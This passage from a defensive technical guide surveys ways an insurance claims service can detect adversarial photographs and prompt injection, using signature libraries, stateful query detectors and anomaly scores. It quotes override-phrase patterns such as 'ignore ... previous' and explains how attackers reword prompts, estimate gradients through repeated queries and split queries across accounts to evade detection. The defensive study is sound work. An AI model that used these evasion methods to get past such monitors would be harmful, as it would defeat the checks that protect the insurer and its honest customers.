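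C2PA lets a validator check whether a certificate is still valid only by asking an online service about that certificate. This reveals to the service which certificate the validator is checking, so C2PA makes the check optional to protect privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better because the list's publisher wouldn't learn which certificate the validator was looking for.

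## Comparing an input with known attacks and recent queries

The fourth layer compares each input with a library of known attacks and with the service's recent queries. Both comparisons need a rule for how similar is too similar, and a loose rule flags more legitimate inputs as the collection grows.

### Four kinds of signature

SHA-256, an exact hash, reduces a file of any length to 32 bytes, so a million hashes fit in 32 MB, and a lookup takes microseconds. Any change to the file changes the hash, so an attacker can defeat it by saving the photograph again. A hash of the decoded pixels does slightly better, because edits to the metadata don't affect it. Two different files practically never share a SHA-256 hash, so false matches come from bad entries in the library. Suppose the insurer's app uploads a black placeholder picture whenever a phone's camera fails, and an attacker sends that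 placeholder with a hostile text. If an analyst adds both the picture and the text to the library, the service will flag every customer whose camera fails.

A perceptual hash records roughly what a picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the photograph to 9 by 8 grey pixels and compares each pixel with its neighbour to the right, writing 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Two pictures match if their hashes differ in no more than, say, 10 bits. Compressing, resizing or slightly brightening a photograph seldom changes which of two neighbours is brighter, so the altered copy usually still matches the original, but a mirrored or heavily cropped copy usually doesn't. Calculating the hash takes little computation once the service has decoded the picture.

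False matches come from pictures with the same layout, such as two silver doors photographed on grey driveways. A perceptual hash also can't distinguish an adversarial example from the genuine photograph it was made from, because changing each colour value by up to 8 hardly affects the hash's 64 bits.

Text rules are patterns such as "ignore", then up to three other words, then "previous". Once the service has put the text into canonical form, they match the variations their author thought of but miss others, such as "disregard what you were told before". Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 hand-written patterns on 524 prompts, 248 of them attacks. The patterns ran in under a millisecond and flagged almost nothing harmless, but they detected only 35 attacks (14.1%). (The published precision of 99.2% doesn't quite fit these counts, since even one false flag alongside 35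 correct ones would give 97.2%.) False matches occur when honest people happen to use the same words, as a customer might in writing, "Please ignore my previous message, the dent is on the left."

Embedding similarity compares meaning, at least roughly. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual method: collect hostile prompts from public repositories, research datasets and security exercises, convert them to embeddings, and flag any new text whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. A common measure of closeness between embeddings a and b is

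cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This method can tolerate synonyms and reordered sentences, and sometimes translation. It needs a model to encode every text. At 10 milliseconds each, a million texts take nearly three hours of processor time a day.

Embeddings produce false matches because a harmless text can have almost the same meaning as an attack. For example, "An engineer has confirmed that the car is a total loss" could be true in one insurance claim but a lie injected by an attacker in another. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that trained classifiers also often flag legitimate questions about attacks. In Corll's tests, two classifiers wrongly flagged 52% and 21% of 2,386 harmless documents that quoted or discussed attacks.

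### The collision problem

A signature that almost never matches an innocent input can still cause trouble in a large library. If each of N independent signatures matches a given innocent input with probability p, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

With p at one in a million, the claims service would see the following:

| Signatures in the library | Chance that an innocent input matches | Honest requests flagged per day |
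|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | about 632,000 |

Even if the largest library caught all 100 attacks, only about one flag in 6,300 would be correct. Each signature would look excellent if tested alone, because it would flag only about one honest request a day, so the company has to test the library as a whole. To limit a million signatures to 100 false flags a day, the company would need a p of about one in 10 billion.

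Real signatures are not independent. Signatures for a thousand variants of one attack tend to match the same innocent texts. The average number of matches per input is still pN, but fewer customers account for the matches, so the table overstates how many customers such a library would flag.

The problem is worse for perceptual hashes when an insurer also wants to catch customers who reuse photographs from earlier claims. If the 64 bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated pictures would differ in 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. Two years of traffic is 730 million photographs, so each new picture would match about seven unrelated ones. Lowering the limit to 5 bits would reduce the false matches to about 330 a day across the whole service. The true number would be higher, because photographs of cars tend to have sky at the top and road at the bottom. Exact hashes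 avoid the problem, but they only catch people who reuse a file without changing it.

### Reworded attacks

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how far a signature filter generalises. The filter had eight text patterns for well-known attacks. In a first test, it stopped all six prompts in the category covering prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules). Maiorano then assembled a larger set of attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, reword each one five times.

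| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Rewordings blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Attempts to extract the system's instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

The perfect score in the first test was therefore weak evidence of how well the filter worked, since it missed four fifths of the larger set before anybody reworded it. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 42%. Maiorano also told Gemini to avoid the trigger words in the originals, which made some drop in detection almost certain. But a real attacker who knew about the filter would do the same, and the result suggests that the filter relied on those words for most of its detections.

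The problem extends beyond text patterns. According to *PromptSleuth* (2025), most defences against prompt injection are accurate on the datasets their developers assembled but do notably worse on new or more varied ones.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a system that combines a similarity search over known jailbreaks with other checks. The researchers reworded known attacks to make them look less like the entries in the library. Only a few per cent of the reworded attacks passed the whole input check, a smaller share than of the originals, possibly because the rewording had weakened them. The other checks account for most of this result, since the rewording was designed to evade the library. It is unclear how many new variants an embedding library would catch by itself.

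### The life of a signature

A signature library needs regular maintenance. In the claims service, this work might begin when a claims handler reads a summary that mentions an engineer's inspection and finds that no engineer ever saw the car.

1. Capture. An analyst retrieves the original request from restricted storage and works out which part of it was hostile. The analyst stores an exact hash of that part and removes the customer's name and policy number from any text that goes into the library. The hash can go live within minutes, because it will match almost nothing else.
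2. Generalisation. The analyst writes a rule or stores an embedding that should also catch similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a way to speed this up, in which a program generates many variants from a few captured jailbreaks. The researchers used the variants to update five kinds of defence, including text patterns and embedding similarity. Protection tended to improve with more captured examples, and a guard model retrained on them did best, even against unfamiliar variants.
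3. Testing on harmless traffic. The team runs the new signature over last week's seven million requests. People have to read the matches, because that traffic also contains about 700 attacks, some of which nobody noticed at the time. A rule that flags 70 honest requests in the week adds 10 false alarms a day. That sounds tolerable, but 500 such rules could add 5,000.
4. Release. For the first few days the signature only writes to a log. After that, the service holds matching requests for further checking, and rejects a request outright only when it matches an exact hash. The team must be able to withdraw a signature quickly. After a flood, for instance, hundreds of customers may truthfully report that an engineer has written off their car.
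5. Expiry. Each rule and embedding has a review date, perhaps 90 days after release. The team retires it if it has caught nothing, or if the current model ignores the attack when someone replays it. Exact hashes can stay, since they take up 32 bytes each and cause few false alarms. Attackers may return to an old method once its rule has gone, so the team should run retired signatures over recent traffic from time to time.

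All of this depends on somebody noticing an attack, so a new attack that fools both the model and the claims handler never enters the library.

### Why attackers send similar pictures

A service can detect an attack it has no captured example of by comparing recent queries with one another. This works because an attacker without access to the model's internals usually has to experiment on the live service.

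Someone with a copy of the damage classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the grade. Someone who can only send photographs has to estimate this by making small changes and watching the answers. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to "destroyed" for a picture x. The attacker picks a random pattern of pixel changes u and a small step σ, and estimates the slope in that direction as

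(f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) / 2σ.

The attacker estimates each slope from two queries that differ only slightly. They repeat this with other patterns, combine the slopes, move the picture a little in the most promising direction and start again.

If the service returns only a grade, the attacker can estimate the probability of "destroyed" by sending many slightly altered copies of the picture and counting how many receive that grade. With the default settings of one such method, NES, a single step takes 200 queries. Other attacks start with a picture that the classifier already grades as destroyed and gradually change it to resemble the photograph of the scratched bumper, while keeping the grade the same. These attacks also produce a long series of similar pictures.

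All these methods depend on feedback. If the insurer's app shows a damage grade, the attacker gets an answer within seconds. If customers learn only the claims handler's decision a week later, 1,000 queries sent one after another would take 19 years. Hiding the grade is therefore a simple protection that the company should consider before building a detector.

Stateful detection looks for a series of similar queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts: a program that extracts features from each query, a store of past queries, a similarity threshold, and a response such as rejecting the query or banning the account. The systems differ mainly in how they extract features. Some people have used the same approach against model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the original's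 answers.

### From accounts to fingerprints

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) started this line of research. Its detector stores each account's recent pictures as lists of 256 numbers, produced by a neural network trained to give similar lists to pictures that look alike. For every new picture, the detector calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest pictures in the account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the history, and the service can ban the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger it.

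The detector was tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The NES attack needed 325,200 queries on average to produce one adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary Attack, which belongs to the second family, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures before it can report an attack, so it can report at most one in every 51 queries, and both results are almost exactly at that maximum. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence makes the attacker pay for a new account after each detection, and even attacks designed to avoid detection needed dozens of accounts.

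Banning accounts suits an insurer better than most online services, because each of its accounts is a policy with a premium. On a website with free accounts, an attacker may be able to replace 288 banned accounts for very little money.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2022) removes the dependence on accounts by comparing each query with those of all users. It compares short fingerprints of the pictures because comparing the pictures directly would be far too slow. In the paper's measurements, checking one picture of 224 by 224 pixels against a million others took 23 minutes.

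Blacklight first rounds each colour value down to a multiple of 50, so 112 and 118 both become 100. It then puts all the values in one row and hashes every run of 50 neighbouring values together with a secret random number called a salt. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,479 hashes. Blacklight sorts these numerically, keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint, and flags a query that shares more than 25 of them with an earlier one. Nearly identical pictures share most of their hashes, and so most of their top 50. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't work out which parts of a picture will end up in its fingerprint.

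Li and colleagues ran five attacks against classifiers for four image datasets. Blacklight detected every attack, typically within seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took between 19 and 48. When the service rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. The 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded against it. The comparison is a little unfair to the older system, because it was designed to ban accounts and can flag at most one query in 51.

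Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1%, but that could still mean wrongly flagging up to 1,000 honest customers a day at the claims service. The rate would probably be higher there because each stored fingerprint adds another chance of a collision, and the service would store a million in a day, while the test sets had at most 50,000 pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) raises a related objection to judging one pair of queries at a time, because harmless queries are sometimes very similar too.

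### Adding the classifier's answers

The similarity of two pictures says little about why somebody sent them. A security camera produces thousands of almost identical frames. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, a system from June 2026, therefore also examine how the classifier's answers change over a series of similar queries. (Soft labels are the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class.)

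The first phase groups similar pictures. It adds a secret offset to the colour values, divides them into steps of 80 and occasionally rounds one up at random, which makes the comparison harder for an attacker to predict. For larger pictures, it samples 75 runs of 50 values and looks them up in a Bloom filter, a compact record of earlier items that sometimes wrongly reports a new item as stored. If more than 7 of the 75 runs match, the query joins a group. This rule is much looser than Blacklight's and, by design, lets in some innocent queries.

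The second phase starts when a group has at least 15 queries. It takes the class that the classifier chose for the first picture and lists the probability of that class for every picture in the group. For a fixed camera, the list might run 0.94, 0.96, 0.93, 0.95, with no pattern. For an attack it might run 0.94, 0.91, 0.87, 0.82, because each query builds on the answers to earlier ones. The Ljung–Box test measures such dependence as

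Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρₖ² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to h,

where n is the number of queries, ρₖ is the correlation between each probability and the one k places earlier, and h is the longest gap considered. The test turns Q into a p-value, the chance that a list without any such dependence would give a value at least as large. The system flags the group if the p-value is below 0.025. The service can use its internal probabilities for this even if customers never see them.

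Lee and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with five attacks. They used Blacklight as the baseline, with both its default settings and settings tuned for the highest overall accuracy. One experiment had 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, each 50 queries long. The harmless sequences were random pictures, noisy copies of a single picture, and successive camera frames.

| System | CIFAR-10: attacks flagged (of 100) | CIFAR-10: harmless flagged (of 300) | ImageNet: attacks flagged (of 100) | ImageNet: harmless flagged (of 300) |
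|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase system | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Blacklight, default | 100 | 197 | 100 | 190 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 53 | 0 | 41 | 0 |

The new system is clearly better on this test, although two thirds of the harmless sequences were the look-alikes it was designed to tolerate. The paper gives the default Blacklight's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 26%, but its own counts work out to 51%. It has no results for other recent detectors, such as PIHA, which uses a perceptual hash.

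In a second experiment, which was closer to real traffic, the researchers hid 20 sequences of 50 attack queries among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames for each attack. The system's average detection rate rounded to 100% on both datasets, compared with 97% and 91% for the default Blacklight. The paper reports an average "false positive rate" of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, where the worst result was 9%. Blacklight's averages were 31% and 42%.

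The paper, however, defines these percentages as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, which is one minus the precision. If 6% of the flags were false and 1,000 were correct, the system wrongly flagged about 64 of 7,000 harmless queries, a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. At the same rate, the claims service would wrongly flag 9,000 honest requests a day. The true number would probably be much lower, because few customers send 15 similar pictures and the service doesn't receive camera footage.

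A customer who walks towards a dent while taking a burst of 20 photographs might still trigger a false alarm, because the probabilities could show a steady trend. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the detector would miss more attacks. In the researchers' calibration with groups of 15 queries, a threshold of 0.025 caught every attack and wrongly flagged 2% of random groups. A threshold of 0.01 removed those false alarms but caught only 52% of attacks.

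The system needs little memory or processing time. On ImageNet pictures, it used about 25 MB of memory and roughly 5 milliseconds per query, without a graphics processor. A day of claims would fill its Bloom filters about 15 times, so the insurer would need larger ones, but they would still fit easily on an ordinary server.

Attacks designed to stay below a similarity threshold sometimes succeeded against Blacklight on ImageNet but never against the new system's first phase. The researchers did not separately test the second phase against an attacker trying to disguise the trend in the answers.

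### Single queries, shared accounts and honest repeats

An attacker may not need to experiment on the service. Adversarial examples made for one model often work on another trained for the same task, so an attacker can prepare the photograph on a substitute classifier and upload it once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, by definition, cannot detect such an attack, and neither can the later systems.

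They suggest combining it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 59% to 16%, close to the retrained classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs. However, retraining had raised that error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%. The same increase at the claims service would mean 68,000 more wrong grades a day in exchange for stopping some fraction of 100 attacks.

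An attacker who doesn't care which picture fools the classifier also doesn't need to make small alterations. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one ordinary picture in 13. A customer could photograph the same scratched bumper from a dozen angles and keep the picture with the highest grade. Each photograph would be genuine, and the series would look like one taken by a careful claimant.

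An attacker can defeat a detector that keeps a separate history for each account by spreading queries over several accounts. A history shared by all users avoids this weakness but makes false matches between unrelated users more likely. The insurer could use a strict threshold across all customers and a looser one within a single policy. Repair garages need a separate arrangement because one garage may legitimately upload hundreds of similar photographs through one account.

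Honest customers also send the same photograph more than once, for example when the app retries a failed upload or when a driver and a garage both submit the same picture. If 2% of requests were repeats, the service would receive 20,000 of them a day. An attacker learns nothing by resending an exact copy to a classifier that always gives identical pictures the same grade, so the service can return the stored grade and leave the copy out of the count. The count then includes only pictures that are similar but not identical, and a few of those are normal in any claim.

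When a series of queries looks suspicious, Li and colleagues prefer rejecting the flagged queries to banning the account, partly because a mistaken rejection harms an honest user less than a mistaken ban. A claims service can reduce the harm further by asking for a new photograph, as it would after a metadata mismatch.

Repeated texts are harder to judge than repeated images. The detectors above all work on images, and Li and colleagues leave language to future work. An attacker refining a prompt injection may well send dozens of similar descriptions, but thousands of honest people will also send similar descriptions the morning after a hailstorm.

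### How long to keep recent queries

The longer a service keeps past queries, the more slowly an attacker must work to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues estimated that if a service kept queries for 100 hours, an attacker using one account would need more than a year to make one adversarial example undetected. Li and colleagues assumed that the stored history was reset daily and found that even their fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset. Both estimates depend on how many queries attacks needed at the time, and newer attacks need fewer.

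Disk space is hardly a reason to keep the query history short. The 256 numbers that Chen and colleagues store take up 512 bytes per picture, or about half a gigabyte a day for the claims service. A Blacklight fingerprint has 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1.6 gigabytes a day. Better reasons are privacy and the risk of false matches, since a 30-day store offers 30 times as many chances of a collision as a one-day store.

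Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Storing fingerprints instead of photographs reduces this risk, but anyone with the fingerprints, the salt and a copy of a photograph could still check whether a customer had sent that photograph to the insurer. Embeddings can reveal more, because they also show which photographs resemble each other.

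Blacklight is designed to change its salt at each reset. If the company also destroys the old salt, any leftover fingerprints become practically useless. Changing the salt abruptly at midnight would let an attacker continue with a clean history, so the service could keep two salts with overlapping lifetimes and fingerprint each picture under both, although this doubles the work. For the claims service, 48 hours is a sensible starting point, with a random code in place of the policy number. Its hashes for finding photographs reused from earlier claims have to last much longer, so they belong in a separate store under the same retention rules as the claims.

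## Scoring a single input for anomalies

If an input matches no stored signature and resembles no recent query, it reaches the fifth layer of the pipeline, where a detector gives it an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service can hold the request for a further check.

An unusual input is not necessarily adversarial. If a flood carries a car into a tree and its owner photographs it at night by torchlight, the picture gets a high anomaly score because the classifier's training data contain almost nothing like it, although the customer is honest. Another customer takes an ordinary photograph of a scratched bumper and changes each colour value by up to 8 until the classifier grades the bumper as destroyed. The altered photograph is still ordinary by most measures and may score low, so a detector that works well on unusual photographs may be useless against altered ones. If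 1% of honest photographs are unusual, the claims service receives 10,000 of them a day alongside its 100 attacks. Holding some of them is still useful, because the classifier is more likely to misgrade unusual photographs.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many honest customers a detector would flag in use.

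### Ranges and rarity in form fields

For a single number, such as a repair estimate, the simplest score is its distance from the usual value:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median. The constant makes z comparable to a count of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. Take seven past estimates for dented doors: 500, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200 and 30,000, the last of them a typing error or an attempted fraud. The median is 900 and the MAD is 200, so a new estimate of 2,400 scores about 5, which is very high. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same estimate would score −0.2, slightly below average, because the one bad value raises the mean to about 5,000 and the standard deviation to about 11,000.

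A cruder version sets a normal range between two quantiles, for example the values that cut off the lowest and highest 0.5% of past claims. Each test flags 1% of honest claims. If a form has five numerical features that vary independently, about 4.9% of honest claims, or 49,000 a day, fall outside at least one range.

Categories have no distance, so a detector can score their rarity instead. If pⱼ is the share of normal claims with the same value, or the same band of values, in field j, then

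score = −Σ ln pⱼ.

A collision claim (60% of claims) with an estimate between 500 and 1,000 (30%) scores 1.7. A theft claim (2%) with an estimate above 50,000 (0.1%) scores 10.8. The second score is too high because the formula treats the fields as independent, and so counts the same fact twice when a stolen car leads to an expensive claim. For the same reason, the formula gives too low a score to two common values that seldom occur together.

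These tests take microseconds and need only a few weeks of ordinary claims. They work best at catching mistakes and careless fraud, because anyone filling in the form can choose a value that passes, such as 900.

### Distance from normal features

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. If two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second point scores much higher because the features usually rise and fall together, so a high value of one almost never occurs with a low value of the other in the normal data.

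Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to the numbers inside an image classifier. A layer near the end of the network reduces each picture to a list of features, f(x). From the training pictures, the researchers calculated the average features μ꜀ of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together within classes. A new picture's score is its squared distance to the nearest class:

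D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀).

The justification was partly theoretical. If the features of each class followed a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance, the best classifier would have the same form as the usual final layer of a neural network. A trained network's features might therefore roughly follow such distributions, though nothing guarantees it.

With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that flagged 5% of normal pictures, the basic score caught 54.5% of pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. Two additions raised this to 96.4%. The first slightly adjusts each picture to bring it closer to its nearest class before measuring the distance, and the second combines distances from several layers.

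The same detector also did well against adversarial examples, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.999 for four kinds of attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier. (The paper's introduction wrongly describes one of these AUCs, 95.8%, as the share of attacks detected.) Those figures come from detectors fitted to examples of the attack they were tested on. When the researchers fitted the detector only to the simplest attack, its AUC against another, DeepFool, fell from 0.92 to 0.78. An insurer will likewise face new attacks without having examples of them to fit its detector to.

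Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data, because with 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries. The matrix has no inverse when some features are exact combinations of others or there are too few pictures. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this happens often, and that the pseudo-inverse is then used instead.

Researchers still use the method as a standard of comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (October 2026) explains that the method relies on adversarial changes pushing a picture away from natural data, as they typically do. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that doesn't.

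### Disagreement with a simplified copy

Small adversarial changes are often fragile. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) used this by running a classifier on both the original picture and a simplified, or "squeezed", copy, then comparing the answers. If g(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to its classes, the score is

‖g(x) − g(squeeze(x))‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences, which runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the damage classifier gives an altered photograph 0.05 for "scratched", 0.10 for "dented" and 0.85 for "destroyed", but gives the squeezed copy 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The differences add up to 1.60. For an honest photograph, the probabilities might move from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.76, 0.18 and 0.06, for a score of 0.08.

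The best configuration for ImageNet photographs used three squeezers: fewer colour levels, a small median filter, and a method that averages similar patches of the picture. It took the highest of the three scores, because different squeezers undo different attacks. It caught 85.9% of successful adversarial examples and flagged 8.3% of ordinary pictures, although the researchers had chosen the threshold to flag no more than 5%. On CIFAR-10, a stricter threshold reduced the share of ordinary pictures flagged from 4.9% to 1.3%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 84.5% to 61.9%.

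The detector was weakest against FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. It caught 43% of FGSM's successful examples on ImageNet and 21% on CIFAR-10. Against six variants of a slower, more refined attack, it caught at least 91% on ImageNet. The researchers suspected that FGSM makes larger changes, which mild squeezing doesn't remove.

Smoothing also fades real scratches, so the damage classifier may grade a legitimate photograph as scratched and its squeezed copy as undamaged. The company should therefore test the squeezers on photographs of light damage first. The method needs no examples of attacks, but with three squeezers the classifier must run four times per photograph, or four million times a day.

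### Perplexity

For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token after seeing the earlier ones. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens) ).

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 4.5, as if each token had been one of four or five equally likely options. If every token has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000.

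Improbable wording does not reliably show that a text's meaning has changed. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Under GPT-2, an early language model, "This film is good" scores 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the score to 237, but misspelling it as "goodd" raises the score to 1,045. At an insurer, text from a customer who types badly or writes in a second language will score higher than an attacker's clear but false sentence saying that an engineer confirmed a total loss.

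Perplexity became popular as a defence because of attacks that append a string of optimised gibberish to a prompt. Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, such a string can be hard to detect in a long text. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3, and 20 gibberish tokens have an average of 9. The perplexity of the whole text is 37, compared with 20 for the ordinary part. A detector that scores windows of ten tokens would give a window inside the gibberish a perplexity of about 8,100.

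In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the windowed filter caught all the gibberish attacks, and the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% on any model. Averaged across five models, however, the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The paper calls that rate untenable for a filter that discards prompts. At the claims service, a filter with an 8.9% rate would flag 89,000 customers a day.

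Later attacks produce readable text. In Google's own tests, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces ordinary language.

A service can improve the anomaly score by giving the model context. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this for computer logs, scoring each entry with a model that was trained on normal logs and also receives earlier entries. An insurer could train a small model on past claims and give it the damage type before the description. A sentence about hailstones would then get a lower anomaly score in a weather claim than in a theft claim. A false but plausible description could still score as normal.

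Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector for readable optimised attacks. It measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, at every position:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every possible next token v.

The detector standardises these values with the median and MAD, as in the repair-estimate example, but takes both from the operator's own fixed instructions instead of from past traffic. It then keeps a running total W of the standardised values Z, resetting it to zero whenever it would turn negative:

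Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).

If the values of Z are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.4, then the values of W are 0.2, 0, 0.1, 1.3, 2.3, 3.7. With a threshold of 3, a single surprising word wouldn't trigger the alarm, but the lasting rise in Z triggers it at the sixth token.

The researchers compared 1,012 attack prompts with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of readable attacks. On LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, perplexity had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the entropy detector reached 0.88. The entropy detector placed 79.6% of its alarms inside the attack string, which would help an analyst find the hostile part of a long text. All the attacks were automatically optimised strings added to harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence of how either method would handle a false sentence that a customer writes by hand.

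### Sparse autoencoders for altered images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for altered pictures sent to vision-language models. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to convert the main model's activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces) into a long list of features and back again with little loss. The autoencoder is called sparse because only a few features are active at once. In SAEgis, at most 64 of the 32,768 features are active for each image token, the model's representation of a small part of the picture.

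The researchers trained autoencoders at nine places inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, using 500,000 ordinary samples and no attacks. Building a detector from them takes three more steps:

1. Score the features. For each picture, a feature's score is its highest activation × ln(1 + the number of image tokens where it is active). A feature that peaks at 2 and is active at 50 tokens scores 7.9, while one that peaks at 8 at a single token scores 5.5. The logarithm stops widespread but weak features from dominating.
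2. Select 256 features. The program subtracts each feature's average score on 800 clean pictures from its average on 100 altered ones, and keeps the 256 with the largest differences.
3. Set the threshold. For every new picture, the detector counts how many of the 256 features are active at each image token and averages the counts. The threshold is the value that 2% of 100 separate clean pictures exceed.

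The strongest version averages the counts from three places, two in the image encoder and one where the encoder's output enters the language model.

The tests used three attacks and three sets of pictures, two of everyday scenes and one of medical images. "Within a dataset" means the features, threshold and test pictures came from the same set. "Across datasets" means the test pictures came from a different set. "Across attacks" means the researchers chose the features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested on two newer ones. The comparison method, which the paper calls "dense", measures how close the main model's raw activations are to the averages for clean and altered pictures. It takes these activations from the same three places in the model.

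| Test | SAEgis: altered flagged | SAEgis: clean flagged | Dense: altered flagged | Dense: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | 97.0% | 2.2% | 98.6% | 2.4% |
| Across datasets | 96.2% | 7.8% | 99.9% | 47% |
| Across attacks | 95.8% | 1.3% | 96.8% | 0.7% |

The paper reports precision, not the share of clean pictures flagged. Each test had 100 clean and 100 altered pictures, so the shares in the table can be calculated from the paper's figures. The sparse features did better almost only when the detector was moved to a new kind of picture. The simpler dense method did as well or slightly better in the other two tests. An older method, PIP, still flagged 2% of clean pictures across datasets, but caught only 70% of the altered ones.

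The averages hide wide variation. SAEgis flagged up to 22% of clean everyday pictures when its features and threshold were chosen on medical images, and up to 13% of clean medical images when they were chosen on everyday ones. The paper says the threshold ensures that at most 2% of clean pictures raise a false alarm, but this holds only if new pictures resemble those used to set it. Even then, 100 pictures is a very small sample. The two or three highest-scoring ones determine the threshold, and if a test flags one clean picture in 100, the true rate could be as high as 5%. At the claims service, even a 2% rate would mean flagging 20,000 honest customers a day.

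The result across attacks also calls for some caution. The two newer attacks activate almost the same features, so they amount to little more than one new attack. The detection rate fell to between 28% and 58% with only the autoencoder at the entrance to the language model. It stayed between 83% and 98% with only the autoencoder in the first layer of image processing, probably because fine texture changes less from attack to attack than the model's overall representation of the image.

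The SAEgis paper also tested a classic anomaly score, the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations. The error was nearly the same for clean and altered pictures, even though the autoencoder had learned only from clean data, so the altered pictures weren't especially unusual by this measure. SAEgis needed examples of attacks to identify which features to count. Ten altered pictures were enough for reasonable results, but none of the tests included an attacker who was trying to keep those features from activating.

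### RangeAD

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, apply the range test from the first family to the inside of the main model. They run ordinary data through a trained network and record the activations of each neuron (a single unit in a layer). The normal range of neuron i is

[Qᵢ(σ), Qᵢ(1 − σ)],

where Qᵢ(σ) is the value that a share σ of its recorded activations fall below. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons outside their ranges. With σ at 1%, an ordinary input should have about 2% of its neurons outside, which is 40 out of 2,000. The researchers suggest a threshold such as 10% of the neurons, or 200.

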